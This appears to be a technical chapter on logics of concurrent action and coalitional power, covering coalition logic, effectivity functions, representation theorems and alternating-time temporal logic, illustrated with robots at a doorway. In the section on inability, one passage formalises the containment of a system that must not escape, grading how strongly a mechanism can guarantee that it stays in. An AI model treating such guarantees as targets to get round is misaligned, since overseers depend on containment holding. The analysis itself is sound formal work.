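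Belardinelli and colleagues also show how to restore exclusive control. Each agent writes its choices into private copies of the variables, and an additional agent reads the copies and sets the real variables, so one step becomes two. This resembles the hidden slots that turn joint steps into turns. The combining rule moves, without getting simpler, into the definition of the additional agent, which has only one available action at each state. Shared control is therefore mainly a convenience for whoever writes the specification.

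### Programs inside formulas

*Dynamic logic*, which Vaughan Pratt and David Harel developed from Hoare's rules in the 1970s, is a language for proving what actions lead to. It treats an action as a program, which is a set of pairs of states. Each pair consists of a state where the program starts and a state where it may then end. If S is a program, the formula [S]Q is true at a state if Q is true in every state where S can end from there, and ⟨S⟩Q is true if Q is true in at least one of them. These single brackets contain a program, unlike the double brackets in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which contain a coalition.

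Programs combine into larger programs. "S; T" means S followed by T, and S* means S repeated any number of times. The formula [S; T]Q is equivalent to [S][T]Q, so a proof about a long program breaks up into proofs about its parts. By the induction axiom for repetition, if P is true now and every repetition of S preserves P, then P is still true after any number of repetitions. In the doorway example, let S be "both go" and let P be "neither is across". One step of S preserves P, so robots that always go together never cross.

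### Three ways to run programs in parallel

The simplest parallel operator is *intersection*. The program S ∩ T contains the pairs of states that S and T share. To use it for the doorway, we must include in the description of each robot's action every result that the other robot might bring about. From *neither*, "a goes" can end in *only a* or *neither*, and "b goes" can end in *only b* or *neither*. Their intersection is *neither*, which is correct. But "b stays" can also end in *only a* or *neither*, so its intersection with "a goes" contains both states, and the formula doesn't determine whether a crosses.

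Adding a record of the latest joint action to every state solves this problem. The action "a goes" then leads to the states whose record includes a going, "b stays" leads to those whose record includes b staying, and only one next state fits both. The Dynamic Logic of Agency reaches a similar result by giving all the actions performed at a moment the same next state.

Because S ∩ T is part of S, anything certain after S is also certain after S ∩ T. The combined action therefore inherits every guaranteed effect of its parts and cannot cancel any of them. If an author specifies that "a goes" always leads to a state where only a is across, and "b goes" always leads to one where only b is across, the two actions have no next state in common. Then [a goes ∩ b goes]Q is true for every Q, including "both are across", because there is no next state in which Q could fail.

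In David Peleg's *concurrent dynamic logic* (1987), a program leads from one state to a set of states, those where its parallel branches end. If S can lead to the set U and T can lead to the set V, then S and T in parallel can lead to the union of U and V. The formula ⟨S⟩Q means that S can lead to a set in which Q is true in every state. So S and T in parallel can achieve Q exactly when each can achieve Q on its own, and a proof about the parallel program splits into two proofs, one for S and one for T.

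This suits a program that starts two independent searches and needs both to succeed, but not the doorway, because the branches' results are never combined into one state. If "a goes" leads to the state *only a* and "b goes" leads to the state *only b*, the parallel program leads to the set containing both states. Exactly one robot is across in each state, so the logic wrongly implies that the two robots can get exactly one of them across by going together.

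The third operator, the *product*, applies to games. In the game logic that Rohit Parikh introduced in 1985, games take the place of programs, and formulas describe what a player can force. Parikh's games are determined, meaning that either one player can force Q or the other can force its opposite. Logicians later added a product, in which two games run side by side and the players in one don't see the moves in the other.

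Suppose robot a chooses "go" or "stay" in one game, and robot b does the same in another. An outcome of the product is a pair of choices. Each robot controls only its own choice, so a can't force the two choices to differ and b can't force them to match. The product therefore isn't determined, just as one step at the doorway isn't. It correctly represents the choices as secret, but a separate rule must still turn each pair of choices into a next state.

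### Conflicting effects, and which method to use

When one agent opens a door and another closes it, the effects contradict each other, and a program can detect that. The doorway case is harder because "a is across" and "b is across" don't contradict each other, so a program can't detect from the description that a rule about the narrow passage is missing. The last column of the table shows what each method predicts when the description covers only a robot going alone.

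| Method | One agent opens a door, another closes it | Both robots go |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent action lists | inconsistent until the author adds a condition | both are across |
| Sets in the situation calculus | contradiction until the author adds a cancellation | both are across |
| A_C | no next state | both are across |
| Bornscheuer and Thielscher's version | either result is possible | both are across |
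| Intersection | no next state | no next state |
| Concurrent dynamic logic | one branch with the door open, one with it closed | one branch with a across, one with b across |

The table omits shared control and the product of games because both need a combining rule from the start. Writing that rule is extra work for the author, but it prevents the silent error that can occur with the methods in the first four rows. An author who uses one of those methods should look for pairs of actions that compete for the same space, tool or file, even if their effects seem compatible.

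The action languages and the planning notation are better for models written by hand, because their rules are short and a new exception usually doesn't require changing the old ones. But adding a rule can invalidate earlier conclusions, so a proof holds only for the description as it stood at the time. Dynamic logic works well for proofs, since its rules break a long program into parts and its induction axiom covers any number of steps, but someone must first work out which states each program can end in.

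The two can work together. Lin and Shoham show for the stolen car that their short theory, with its assumption about cancellations, has the same consequences as a longer theory in ordinary logic that states everything explicitly. An author can write the short version and prove things from the long one. Some action languages define the whole model. In C, which Giunchiglia and Lifschitz (1998) introduced in *An Action Language Based on Causal Explanation*, the rules determine a diagram of states and transitions. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, describes its successor C+ in the same way and adds rules for norms and institutions, including rules by which one action counts as another, such as raising a hand at an auction counting as a bid. Each transition is labelled with what happened in it, so the diagram is also a model for dynamic logic. An author could describe the doorway in a few lines, let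 a program generate the states and transitions, and check formulas such as [both go](neither is across) on the result.

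## Deciding which joint actions are possible

Two of the methods for combining actions, A_C and intersection, can leave a joint action with no next state. A standard concurrent game model doesn't allow this, because it gives every full joint action exactly one next state. The modeler must therefore decide whether "both robots go" is an action that fails or a combination that can't occur. In the doorway example, this choice determines whether a robot can guarantee that it gets across.

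### Three assumptions and their exceptions

The standard model makes three assumptions about every state:

- *Seriality*: every coalition has at least one available joint action.
- *Independence of agents*: if two coalitions have no member in common, any available joint action of one can be combined with any available joint action of the other.
- *Determinism*: every available full joint action has exactly one next state.

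Seriality, independence of agents, and determinism are often reasonable assumptions. Li and Ju (2024) point out in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* that seriality holds whenever agents have the option of doing nothing, and that independence and determinism hold in rock-paper-scissors. But in *A minimal coalition logic*, they argue that each of the three can fail.

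Seriality fails when a game ends. Once somebody has won at rock-paper-scissors, the players have no moves left. A standard model can represent this only with a final state that leads back to itself, where each player's only action is to do nothing. Li and Ju find this mostly harmless, but it makes some odd statements true. In such a state, every coalition can guarantee whatever is already the case, so the loser can guarantee that the winner has won. They suggest labelling final states and not counting anything there as an ability.

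Independence fails when two agents compete for one thing. In Li and Ju's simplest example, a room contains two agents and one chair. Either agent can sit down, but not both. In an example they take from Sergot, a vase can be in one of three places. Agent a can move it between "in" and "out", and agent b can move it between "out" and "over". When the vase is "out", either agent can move it, but they can't both move it at the same time.

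Determinism fails when chance affects the result, as when two players throw dice and the higher number wins, or when someone lifts one end of a table and the vase on it may fall and may break. A model can also look random because it leaves out agents whose actions affect the result.

Independence has a philosophical defence. Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, quotes Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, whose stit logic includes a similar condition. They hold that one agent's choice can limit another's options only if the first choice lies in the causal past of the second, so two truly simultaneous choices cannot rule each other out.

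Sergot replies that modellers sometimes put actions that happen in sequence into a single step, and that independence is then unwanted. In one of his examples, a sniper can shoot a person only if that person jumps from a building. In a one-step model, the combination "doesn't jump, shoots" has no outcome, so independence fails. If the jump and the shot are separate steps, independence holds at each step, so the failure came from putting both actions in one step. The chair example can be treated similarly, by modelling how the two agents approach the chair. Sergot warns, however, that finer steps don't solve every problem.

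### The general model

A *general concurrent game model* drops all three assumptions. At each state s, it gives every full joint action a set of possible next states, which may contain one state, several or none. Everything else follows from these sets. If σ is a joint action of a coalition A, its possible next states are

out(s, σ) = the union of out(s, j) for all full joint actions j that contain σ.

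The joint action σ is *available* at s if this set isn't empty, that is, if at least one full joint action containing σ has an outcome. The definition of "can guarantee" stays the same, except that the coalition's joint action must be available. Otherwise, a coalition could guarantee anything by choosing a joint action with no next state, just as everything was true after an empty intersection of programs.

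In a standard model, each available action of agent a can be combined with every available action of agent b, while the general model requires only that it can be combined with at least one of them. Li and Ju call an action *conditionally available* if an agent's ability to take it depends on what other agents do in the same step.

Every full joint action includes an action by each agent, so if one agent has no available action at a state, no full joint action has an outcome there, and the other agents have no available action either. In Li and Ju's example, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory with a damaged gas container and one gas mask. Once one of them dies, neither has an available action. For the survivor to keep acting, the model must include a "do nothing" action for the dead man.

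Keeping or dropping each assumption gives eight classes of models. Chen and colleagues label them by the initials of the assumptions kept, with ε for none. The doorway gives an example of each. In the table, a robot that "may stall" sometimes stays in the left room even when it tries to go alone.

| Class | If both robots go | A robot that goes alone | Once both are across |
|---|---|---|---|
| SID | they block each other | always crosses | they keep doing nothing |
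| SI | they block each other | may stall | they keep doing nothing |
| SD | impossible | always crosses | they keep doing nothing |
| ID | they block each other | always crosses | the model ends |
| S | impossible | may stall | they keep doing nothing |
| I | they block each other | may stall | the model ends |
| D | impossible | always crosses | the model ends |
| ε | impossible | may stall | the model ends |

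SID is the class of standard models. The models in a class must satisfy the assumptions in its label and may also satisfy the others, so the classes overlap and every standard model belongs to all eight. Each assumption has a matching axiom in the logic of what coalitions can guarantee.

Several logicians had already dropped some of the assumptions. According to *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (Chen and Ju, 2025), Royakkers and Hughes argued in 2001 that independence doesn't hold in general and used models without independence or determinism. Jiang and Naumov later used models without determinism, as did Boudou and Lorini.

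### The doorway worked out twice

Suppose both robots are in the left room and a robot going alone always crosses. In one version of the model, "both go" is a failed attempt that leads back to *neither*, while in the other it has no next state. The other three combinations have the same results in both versions.

If "both go" is a failed attempt, the model is the same as the original doorway, where a can't guarantee that it gets across. If "both go" is impossible, a can still go, because "a goes, b stays" has an outcome. That outcome, *only a*, is the only possible next state if a goes, so a can guarantee that it gets across. The same reasoning applies to b.

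| After one step from *neither* | "Both go" fails | "Both go" is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Possible next states if a goes | *only a*, *neither* | *only a* |
| Can a guarantee that a is across? | no | yes |
| Can b guarantee that b is across? | no | yes |
| Can a guarantee that b is not across? | yes | yes |
| Can a and b together guarantee that both are across? | no | no |

Both versions describe the same doorway, where at most one robot can cross per step, but they differ on whether a robot can get itself across. In the version where "both go" is impossible, b can guarantee that it gets across, and a can guarantee that b doesn't. Independence rules out such a pair of guarantees, because a and b could then act on both at once, and b would be both across and not across in the next state.

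A model that treats robots a and b both going as impossible doesn't cover what happens if both decide to go. "Can guarantee" then means only that a's action succeeds whenever a is able to take it, and whether a is able to take it depends on b. This is a poor basis for a promise about a robot that chooses its own commands. If the robots' controllers send commands separately, both can send "go", so the model needs a next state for that case.

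### Treating every action as an attempt

An author could avoid impossible combinations by treating every action as an attempt. For example, two people can both try to sit on one chair, even though they can't both succeed. Li and Ju, following Sergot, acknowledge that independence holds for attempts, but they reject always using them. They argue that people can always try, so every joint action would be available and availability would become trivial. Yet "they can't sit at the same time" is a meaningful statement. They add that attempts often conflict with determinism, because when both people try to sit, who gets the chair may depend on chance.

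The objection about availability is the weaker one. The model can still express the fact about the chair as a fact about results, since even the two people together can't guarantee that both are sitting after the step. Treating actions as attempts doesn't require every action to be available either. A robot without a gripper can't try to grip, and a standard model can leave that action out at any state. This treatment only stops one agent's choice from removing another's options in the same step.

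The objection is reasonable when a model describes completed actions rather than commands. For example, a historian using a list of seatings to work out who sat where does not need to consider failed attempts, and the list cannot include "both sat on the chair."

The conflict with determinism arises only in some cases. If both robots' attempts at the doorway always fail, the model remains deterministic. If the stronger robot sometimes squeezes through, the modeller can give "both go" two possible next states, which makes the model nondeterministic. Li and Ju suggest instead specifying which ways of trying let robot a through and which don't. With three ways of going, each robot has four actions at *neither*, and the number of full joint actions there rises from 4 to 16. This restores determinism but requires a larger table, and it works only if the modeller knows enough about the robots to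 fill it in.

Li and Ju also ask whether a standard model can imitate the failure of each assumption. A label on final states imitates the lack of seriality, and an additional agent imitates the lack of determinism. They know of no natural way to imitate the lack of independence. We could send every impossible combination of actions to a special *error* state and ask whether a coalition can guarantee "p or error", but this fails when the coalition's members conflict. It works for a single robot, since a can guarantee "a is across or error" by going. However, the two robots together can guarantee "both are across or error" by both going, although they can't both cross.

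### Treating the environment as an agent

An author can keep the model deterministic by adding an agent called the environment, whose choices represent chance and everybody the model leaves out. In the dice game, the environment has three actions, "a higher", "b higher" and "equal", and the players' only action is to throw. Each full joint action, which includes the environment's action, then leads to one next state.

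Adding the environment as an agent does not change what the original agents can guarantee. The environment is never in their coalition, so a guarantee must hold whatever it chooses, that is, for every possible result of chance. Li and Ju regard the resulting logic as essentially the standard one. However, the coalition of all agents now includes the environment, so it can guarantee any result that can occur. Player a and the environment together can guarantee that a throws the higher number. A program that lists which coalitions can guarantee a win should therefore leave out those that contain the environment.

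Li and Ju report an objection by Sergot to treating nature as an agent. Suppose that either of two agents can throw a vase out of a window, that the vase may or may not break, and that one of them throws it and it breaks. It seems strange to think that nature did something to contribute to this result. We can more easily accept that nature makes rain, so treating nature as an agent isn't equally odd in every case.

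The objection matters when someone asks who broke the vase, but not when calculating ability, where the environment's choices only serve to list the possible results. In the enlarged model, the thrower alone doesn't guarantee that the vase breaks, but the thrower and the environment together do, so the environment appears to share the blame. An author can use the extra agent to compute guarantees, then return to sets of possible next states before asking about responsibility.

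### Which assumptions to keep

For turn-based software, a specifier loses nothing by keeping independence, because only one agent has a real choice at each state. Every waiting agent needs a "wait" action. If the specifier forgets it, the agent whose turn it is has no available action either, and no coalition can guarantee even a statement that is always true, which is a clear sign of the mistake. Seriality should be dropped only where the program really stops, and the specifier must then also define "always" and "until" for runs that end. If the specifier keeps seriality by letting final states lead back to themselves, a missing label on such a state can make a crashed or finished agent appear to still have abilities.

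Agents that share a file, a tool or a doorway usually choose their commands separately. Whoever writes the specification should then keep the assumption of independence, model the commands as attempts, and specify what happens when they conflict. For example, two coding agents can both send a command to write to the same file, and the next state depends on whether the later write replaces the earlier one or a lock rejects one of them. If the specification implies that one agent can guarantee that a file has certain contents while another can guarantee that it doesn't, it models the joint actions incorrectly.

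Dropping independence is safer when one controller chooses every agent's action, as in Boutilier and Brafman's planner, because the controller can avoid the forbidden combinations. In the doorway example, the two versions give the same results for everything that the two robots can guarantee together.

A model of machines with random faults should drop determinism or include the environment as an agent. If it stays deterministic and leaves the faults out, a single trial can prove it wrong, because a robot may do exactly what the model prescribes for a guaranteed crossing and still stall. Dropping determinism can make the model too pessimistic, however, since a set of possible next states doesn't distinguish a fault that occurs half the time from one that occurs once in a million steps. If any attempt to cross may stall, however rarely, the robot can't guarantee that it will ever get across,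 because it might stall every time. When this leaves almost no guarantees in the model of a reliable machine, the model needs probabilities instead of sets of possible states.

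## Stating what a group can guarantee in one step

A table of the doorway model shows what each coalition can guarantee, but tables become impractical as models grow. Coalition logic is a language for stating one-step guarantees, with rules for deriving one guarantee from others. These rules hold in every model of a given class, so a designer can also use them to find contradictions in a list of requirements before building a model.

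### The language and its axioms

Coalition logic uses the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ without temporal operators. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* writes the operator as [A]. Every guarantee concerns the next state, so the word "next" can drop out: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(a is across) means that robot a can guarantee that it is across after one step. The truth condition is the definition of "can guarantee" applied to a single step:

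⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at state s if A has an available joint action σ such that φ is true at every state in out(s, σ).

Nested operators cover any fixed number of steps, but claims about an unlimited number need the temporal operators.

An axiom is a pattern whose instances are all true at every state of every model in a class. A list of axioms, together with rules of derivation, is *complete* if it yields every formula true throughout the class. Pauly proved such a list complete for standard models. Li and Ju give an equivalent list with one axiom each for seriality, independence and determinism. In the table, φ and ψ are any formulas, ⊤ is always true, ⊥ is always false, ∅ is the empty coalition and "all" is the coalition of all agents.

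| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | not ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⊥ | No coalition can guarantee a contradiction. |
| Monotonicity of goals | if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(if φ then ψ), then: if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ | If φ cannot come true without ψ, whoever can guarantee φ can guarantee ψ. |
| Monotonicity of coalitions | if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ then ⟨⟨B⟩⟩φ, where B contains A | New members never take a guarantee away. |
| Seriality | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⊤ | Every coalition has some available joint action. |
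| Independence | if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ, then ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩(φ and ψ), where A and B share no member | Separate coalitions can combine their guarantees. |
| Determinism | if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ or ψ), then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ or ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ψ | If A can guarantee "φ or ψ" but not φ, all agents together can guarantee ψ. |

All six hold at the doorway in the state *neither*. Seriality holds because each robot can stay, and liveness holds because every full joint action leads to a next state, where no contradiction is true. At most one robot crosses per step, so if a is across after the step, b is still in the left room. The two robots can guarantee that a is across, so they can also guarantee that b is not, as monotonicity of goals requires. Robot a can guarantee alone that b is not across, by going, and the two robots can still guarantee it together, as monotonicity of coalitions requires.

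By the independence axiom, if two coalitions with no common member can each guarantee a result, together they can guarantee both results. If robot a goes, it guarantees that b is not across, and if b goes, it guarantees that a is not across. Together they can guarantee that neither is across by both going. The axiom would be false for coalitions with a common member. Robot a can go to guarantee that b is not across, or stay to guarantee that a is not across, but it cannot do both in one step, and it has no single action that guarantees both results.

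To check the determinism axiom, suppose that robot a goes, which guarantees that either a is across or neither robot is. Robot a cannot guarantee that it is across, so the axiom implies that the two robots together can guarantee that neither is across, and they can. The same reasoning applies to any group A. If A's joint action guarantees "φ or ψ" but leaves open a next state where φ is false, then ψ is true in that state. Some joint action of all the agents leads to that state and, under determinism, to no other, so all the agents together can guarantee ψ.

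### Dropping axioms

Li and Ju call the logic without the last three axioms minimal coalition logic. It describes models that need not satisfy any of the three assumptions, and it consists of propositional logic, the first three axioms and two rules. The first rule derives ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". Under the second, if φ is provable, then the empty coalition can guarantee φ wherever some coalition can guarantee something.

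Adding back any combination of the three axioms gives one of eight logics, and Li and Ju prove each of them complete for its class of models. They reduce the question of whether a formula is true in every model of a class to the same question about formulas with fewer layers of operators, and repeat this until no operators remain.

Each axiom fails in some variant of the doorway example. Where "both go" is impossible, each robot can guarantee that it gets across, but the two cannot guarantee that both do, so independence fails. Where the model ends once both robots are across, no coalition can guarantee even ⊤ in that state. Determinism fails where a lone robot may stall, because in the state *only a* the empty coalition cannot rule out that b crosses, and both robots together cannot guarantee that b crosses.

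Pauly's list contains a different axiom for the coalition of all agents, which says that all agents together can guarantee whatever the empty coalition cannot rule out. Li and Ju point out that this axiom requires seriality as well as determinism. In a final state where nobody can act, no coalition can guarantee anything. The empty coalition therefore rules nothing out, yet all agents together can guarantee nothing, so the axiom fails. Someone who models programs that stop should therefore use Li and Ju's determinism axiom.

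An axiom can also hold in a model that violates the matching assumption. Suppose a model of the two people and the single chair has only one possible next state, which doesn't record who is sitting. The model violates independence of agents, but every coalition can guarantee exactly what is true in that next state, so the independence axiom holds. Checking the axioms can therefore reveal that a combination of actions is missing, but it cannot show that none are missing.

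### Being unable and being prevented

In a standard model, if a coalition can guarantee φ, the other agents cannot guarantee "not φ". Wang (2026) stresses in *A Logic of Inability* that the converse is false. At the doorway, a cannot guarantee that one of the robots is across after the step, and b cannot guarantee that neither is, because b would have to copy a's choice without knowing it.

Wang's examples of inability include containment, where people trust a mechanism because the system inside cannot get around it. Requiring only that the system cannot guarantee its escape is too weak, since it may still escape if the other agents happen to act in a way that helps it. A stronger requirement is that the other agents can guarantee that it stays in, though they must then choose the right joint action. The strongest is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(the system stays in), which means that the system stays in whatever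 anyone does. In a standard model, this is equivalent to all the agents together, including the system, being unable to guarantee an escape.

### Models without actions

An *effectivity function* lists the sets of next states that each coalition can force. Game theorists used such functions before logicians did, to describe the power of groups of voters. In the state *neither*, robot a can force the set {neither, only a}, because going leads to one of those two states. It can therefore also force every set that contains both states. In a finite model, the smallest sets a coalition can force thus determine all the others.

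| Coalition | Smallest sets that it can force at *neither* |
|---|---|
| nobody | {neither, only a, only b} |
| a | {neither, only a} and {neither, only b} |
| b | {neither, only a} and {neither, only b} |
| a and b | {neither}, {only a} and {only b} |

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true exactly when A can force the set of states where φ is true. The table contains no actions, and very different games can share it. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013) give the example of two people who each choose between Bach and Stravinsky in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*. The table also describes this game if "only a" becomes "both chose Bach", "only b" becomes "both chose Stravinsky" and "neither" becomes "they chose differently". The guarantees match even though the robots get one of them across by choosing different actions, while the two people end up together by choosing the same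 one.

A list of the sets of states a coalition can force may have up to 2ⁿ − 1 entries when there are n states, or 1,048,575 when there are 20. *Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) shortens these lists by recording only the value of one variable, such as which of three agents holds a resource. A coalition might then be able to force "agent 1 or agent 2 holds it", whatever else is true of the next state.

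Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, considers effectivity functions "too crude" to capture every aspect of an interaction, but thinks they capture the essential facts about power. One result concerns agents who gain nothing by cooperating, meaning that whatever they can all force together, some one of them can force alone. In that case, one particular agent controls the outcome. If agent a could force one next state and agent b a different one, both could act at once, and the next state would have to be two different states, which is impossible. The same agent must therefore be able to force every outcome. So in any step that no single agent controls, the whole group can force something that none of its members can force alone.

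### Which lists come from a game

The lists that come from a standard model have five properties:

- a coalition that can force a set can force every larger set;
- no coalition can force the empty set;
- every coalition can force the set of all states;
- if two coalitions without a common member can force X and Y, their union can force the overlap of X and Y;
- if the empty coalition cannot force the next state to lie outside X, all the agents together can force it to lie in X.

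These are Pauly's axioms restated for sets. In his *representation theorem*, Pauly also claimed the converse, that any lists with these properties come from some game. The converse allows a logician to leave actions out, because if every such list comes from a game, any conclusion about all such lists is also a conclusion about all games, and vice versa.

Goranko and colleagues found a counterexample with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The only agent can force any infinite set, and the empty coalition can force any set that lacks only finitely many numbers. All five properties hold. But the empty coalition can force "not 1", "not 2" and so on for every number, so no number is a possible next state, whereas a game must have at least one. Pauly's proof constructed a game in which each agent picks sets on behalf of the coalitions it belongs to. No agent belongs to the empty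 coalition, so the construction did not ensure that the game preserved its powers.

The corrected theorem also requires the sets that the empty coalition can force to include a smallest one, which is then the set of all possible next states. Equivalently, whenever all the agents together can force a set, they can force one particular state in it. Goranko and colleagues call lists that meet this condition *truly playable* and prove that they are exactly the ones that come from games. The condition always holds when there are finitely many states, so the error does not affect the doorway. It also does not affect Pauly's axioms, because any formula that fails in some model made of lists also fails in a finite one. Lists that fail the condition can be repaired by adding an agent who picks the next state whenever the others leave several open. This preserves what every coalition of the original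 agents can force, except the empty one.

A designer can use the theorem in the other direction, by writing down the powers that each coalition should have and checking the conditions. If the conditions hold, some set of rules gives the agents exactly those powers. When the requirements are formulas, the designer checks their *satisfiability*, meaning whether some model makes them all true at the same state. For example, no standard model satisfies the requirements that a can guarantee that it gets across, that b can guarantee that it gets across, and that the two together cannot guarantee both.

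Pauly proved that satisfiability for coalition logic is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to take exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from coalitions whose members combine their strategies. Without such combinations, the problem would be NP-complete, so a program could at least check a proposed solution quickly.

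### What the lists miss

At the warehouse gate, robot a can open, close or delegate to robot b, and if delegation is broken, delegating closes the gate. The sets that a coalition can force, which an effectivity function lists, are its *alpha powers*. Its actual powers are only the exact sets of next states that its joint actions leave possible. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*, list both kinds for every coalition:

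| Coalition | Alpha powers, both versions | Actual powers, delegation works | Actual powers, delegation broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | {closed, open} | {closed, open} | {closed, open} |
| a | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} | {closed}, {open} |
| b | {closed, open} | {closed, open} | {closed, open} |
| a and b | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} | {closed}, {open} | {closed}, {open} |

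When delegation is broken, a has the alpha power {closed, open} only because that set contains {closed}. When delegation works, {closed, open} is also what delegating leaves possible. The alpha powers are the same in both cases because they include every superset of a set that an action leaves possible. For the same reason, we can compute the alpha powers from the actual powers but not the reverse.

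Only a's row differs between the two versions. Because a may override b, the gate may end up open or closed whichever input b gives, so b's powers don't show whether its input ever affects the gate. To find out, a designer must look at which states a's actions leave open. At the doorway, the actual powers add nothing, because neither of a robot's two actions leaves open every state that the other does.

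### Which actual powers can occur together

Alpha powers have a representation theorem, so logicians would like one for actual powers. Chen and colleagues prove one for two agents in all eight classes of models. The lists of powers must meet four basic conditions: the empty coalition has at most one power, no power is the empty set, every power of a larger coalition lies inside some power of each smaller coalition within it, and every power of a smaller coalition is a union of powers of the larger one. For instance, at the working gate, a's power {closed, open} is the union of {closed} and {open}, which are powers of a and b together. Seriality, independence and determinism each add one condition.

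*Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli 2026) solves the problem for any number of agents, but only for the powers of single agents in standard models. With at least two agents, three conditions are enough: every agent has some power, every agent's powers cover the same states in total, and if we pick one power for each agent, the chosen sets always have a state in common.

The proof constructs a game. When there are finitely many states, numbered from 0, each agent chooses one of its sets and one number. The game adds the numbers, starting again from 0 after the last state. If the state with the resulting number lies in all the chosen sets, it comes next. Otherwise the lowest-numbered state in their overlap comes next. An agent that chooses the set X keeps the next state inside X. Every state in X remains possible, because the other agents can choose sets that contain it and numbers that bring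 the total to it.

The problem is harder with three agents because coalitions such as {a, b} and {b, c} can overlap without either containing the other. The two-agent conditions never compare such coalitions directly, yet the powers of both come from a single full joint action, so b must do the same thing in each. A similar conflict arises if a and b must choose the same colour, b and c must choose the same colour, and a and c must choose different ones. Each pair can satisfy its own rule, but the three agents can't satisfy all the rules at once. Chen and colleagues give a three-agent example that meets the simple conditions but does not come from any model.

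A July 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues extends the theory to any finite number of agents. They use *power profiles*, which contain one actual power for each coalition, and require that enough profiles fit together. This characterises actual powers in the four classes of models that don't assume independence. They also characterise alpha powers in these classes, with simpler conditions.

For the four classes with independence, they give conditions only in terms of indices that stand for full joint actions. These are enough to prove a theorem, but the indices reintroduce actions. They also derive a natural condition on profiles from independence and show that it isn't sufficient. So for three or more agents, there is still no description in terms of powers alone for models with independence, which include the standard ones.

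### Saying what a choice leaves open

Coalition logic can't express the difference between the two gates, so specifying that delegation must work requires another operator. *Socially Friendly Coalition Logic*, which Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist introduced in 2018, has formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ). This means that A has a single joint action that guarantees φ and still lets the other agents bring about any one of ψ₁ to ψₖ. In terms of actual powers, A must have one in which φ is true in every state and each ψ is true in at least one state.

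At the gate, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(⊤; the gate is open, the gate is closed) is true only if delegation works. If delegation is broken, a can still bring about either result, but no single action leaves both possible. At the doorway, a can stay, which guarantees that a is not across and leaves b free to cross or not. Going would rule out b's crossing. Chen and colleagues report a complete list of axioms for two agents, but completeness for more agents is open. Their representation theorems would let logicians study that question without keeping track of actions.

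Ciardelli's logic has operators that apply to questions as well as statements. An agent *determines* the answer to a question if the answer isn't settled beforehand but any action the agent takes will settle it. In the main example, Alice moulds a clay animal while Bob picks a colour for it without looking, so Alice determines the animal's shape and Bob determines its colour. Charlie asked for a red cat and got a blue one, so he should complain to Bob.

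Under this definition, a determines whether the gate is open when delegation is broken, because each of its three actions settles whether it is open. When delegation works, a no longer determines this, because delegating leaves the answer to b. But b doesn't determine it either, since a can override b's input. At the doorway, neither robot determines the answer to any yes-or-no question about the next state. The state *neither* is possible after each of a robot's actions, so if every action settled the answer, it would always be the answer that is correct in *neither*, and would have been settled before the robot acted.

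Ciardelli proves that this logic can express the same statements as Socially Friendly Coalition Logic restricted to single agents, but translating a formula about what an agent determines into the latter can make it exponentially longer. Socially Friendly Coalition Logic is more suitable when a group must leave something open for others, because Ciardelli's operators apply only to individuals.

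## Stating and checking what a group can guarantee over time

A formula of coalition logic covers a fixed number of steps, but designers often can't set that number in advance. They may require that a robot eventually gets across, or that a system never reaches a failure state. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) can express such requirements because it combines the coalition operator with temporal operators. Alur and colleagues presented it at a conference in 1997 and published the full theory in 2002.

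### Formulas and strategies

An ATL formula consists of basic statements joined by "not", "and" and "or", and it may also contain three kinds of claims about a coalition A:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next φ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always φ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ until ψ)

Here φ and ψ are ATL formulas, so one formula can be nested inside another. "Eventually φ" is short for "⊤ until φ". A temporal operator must come directly after a coalition operator, which rules out ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ always eventually φ. Because of this restriction, checking ATL formulas takes little computation.

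A goal that takes several steps requires a *strategy*, a rule that gives an agent one of its available actions for every finite sequence of states that may have occurred so far. For example, robot a's strategy could be "go as long as both robots are in the left room, and otherwise stay". An agent's choice may depend on the states so far but not on what the others are doing in the current step, so the choices remain simultaneous.

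Suppose that every member of A follows a strategy, and call these strategies F. Then out(s, F) is the set of runs from s in which the members of A always act as F prescribes, while the other agents take any available actions. If ψ is a temporal operator applied to formulas, the truth condition is:

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at state s if the members of A have strategies F such that ψ is true of every run in out(s, F).

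For "next", only the first action of each strategy matters, so the condition is the same as in coalition logic. Coalition logic is therefore the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is "next".

ATL also contains *computation tree logic* (CTL), a standard language for systems that run by themselves. CTL has the operators ∃ψ, "some run satisfies ψ", and ∀ψ, "every run satisfies ψ". In ATL these are ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ψ and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ, because all the agents together can bring about any possible run, and the empty coalition can guarantee only what happens in every run. ATL adds the coalitions in between. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol for processors that share memory. A designer wants no processor to be shut out of a memory cell forever. An earlier CTL requirement was that from every reachable state, some run lets the processor read and some run lets it write. A protocol can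 meet this requirement even if the processor needs help from all the others to read or write. The ATL version requires that the processor can guarantee by itself that it eventually reads, and likewise that it eventually writes.

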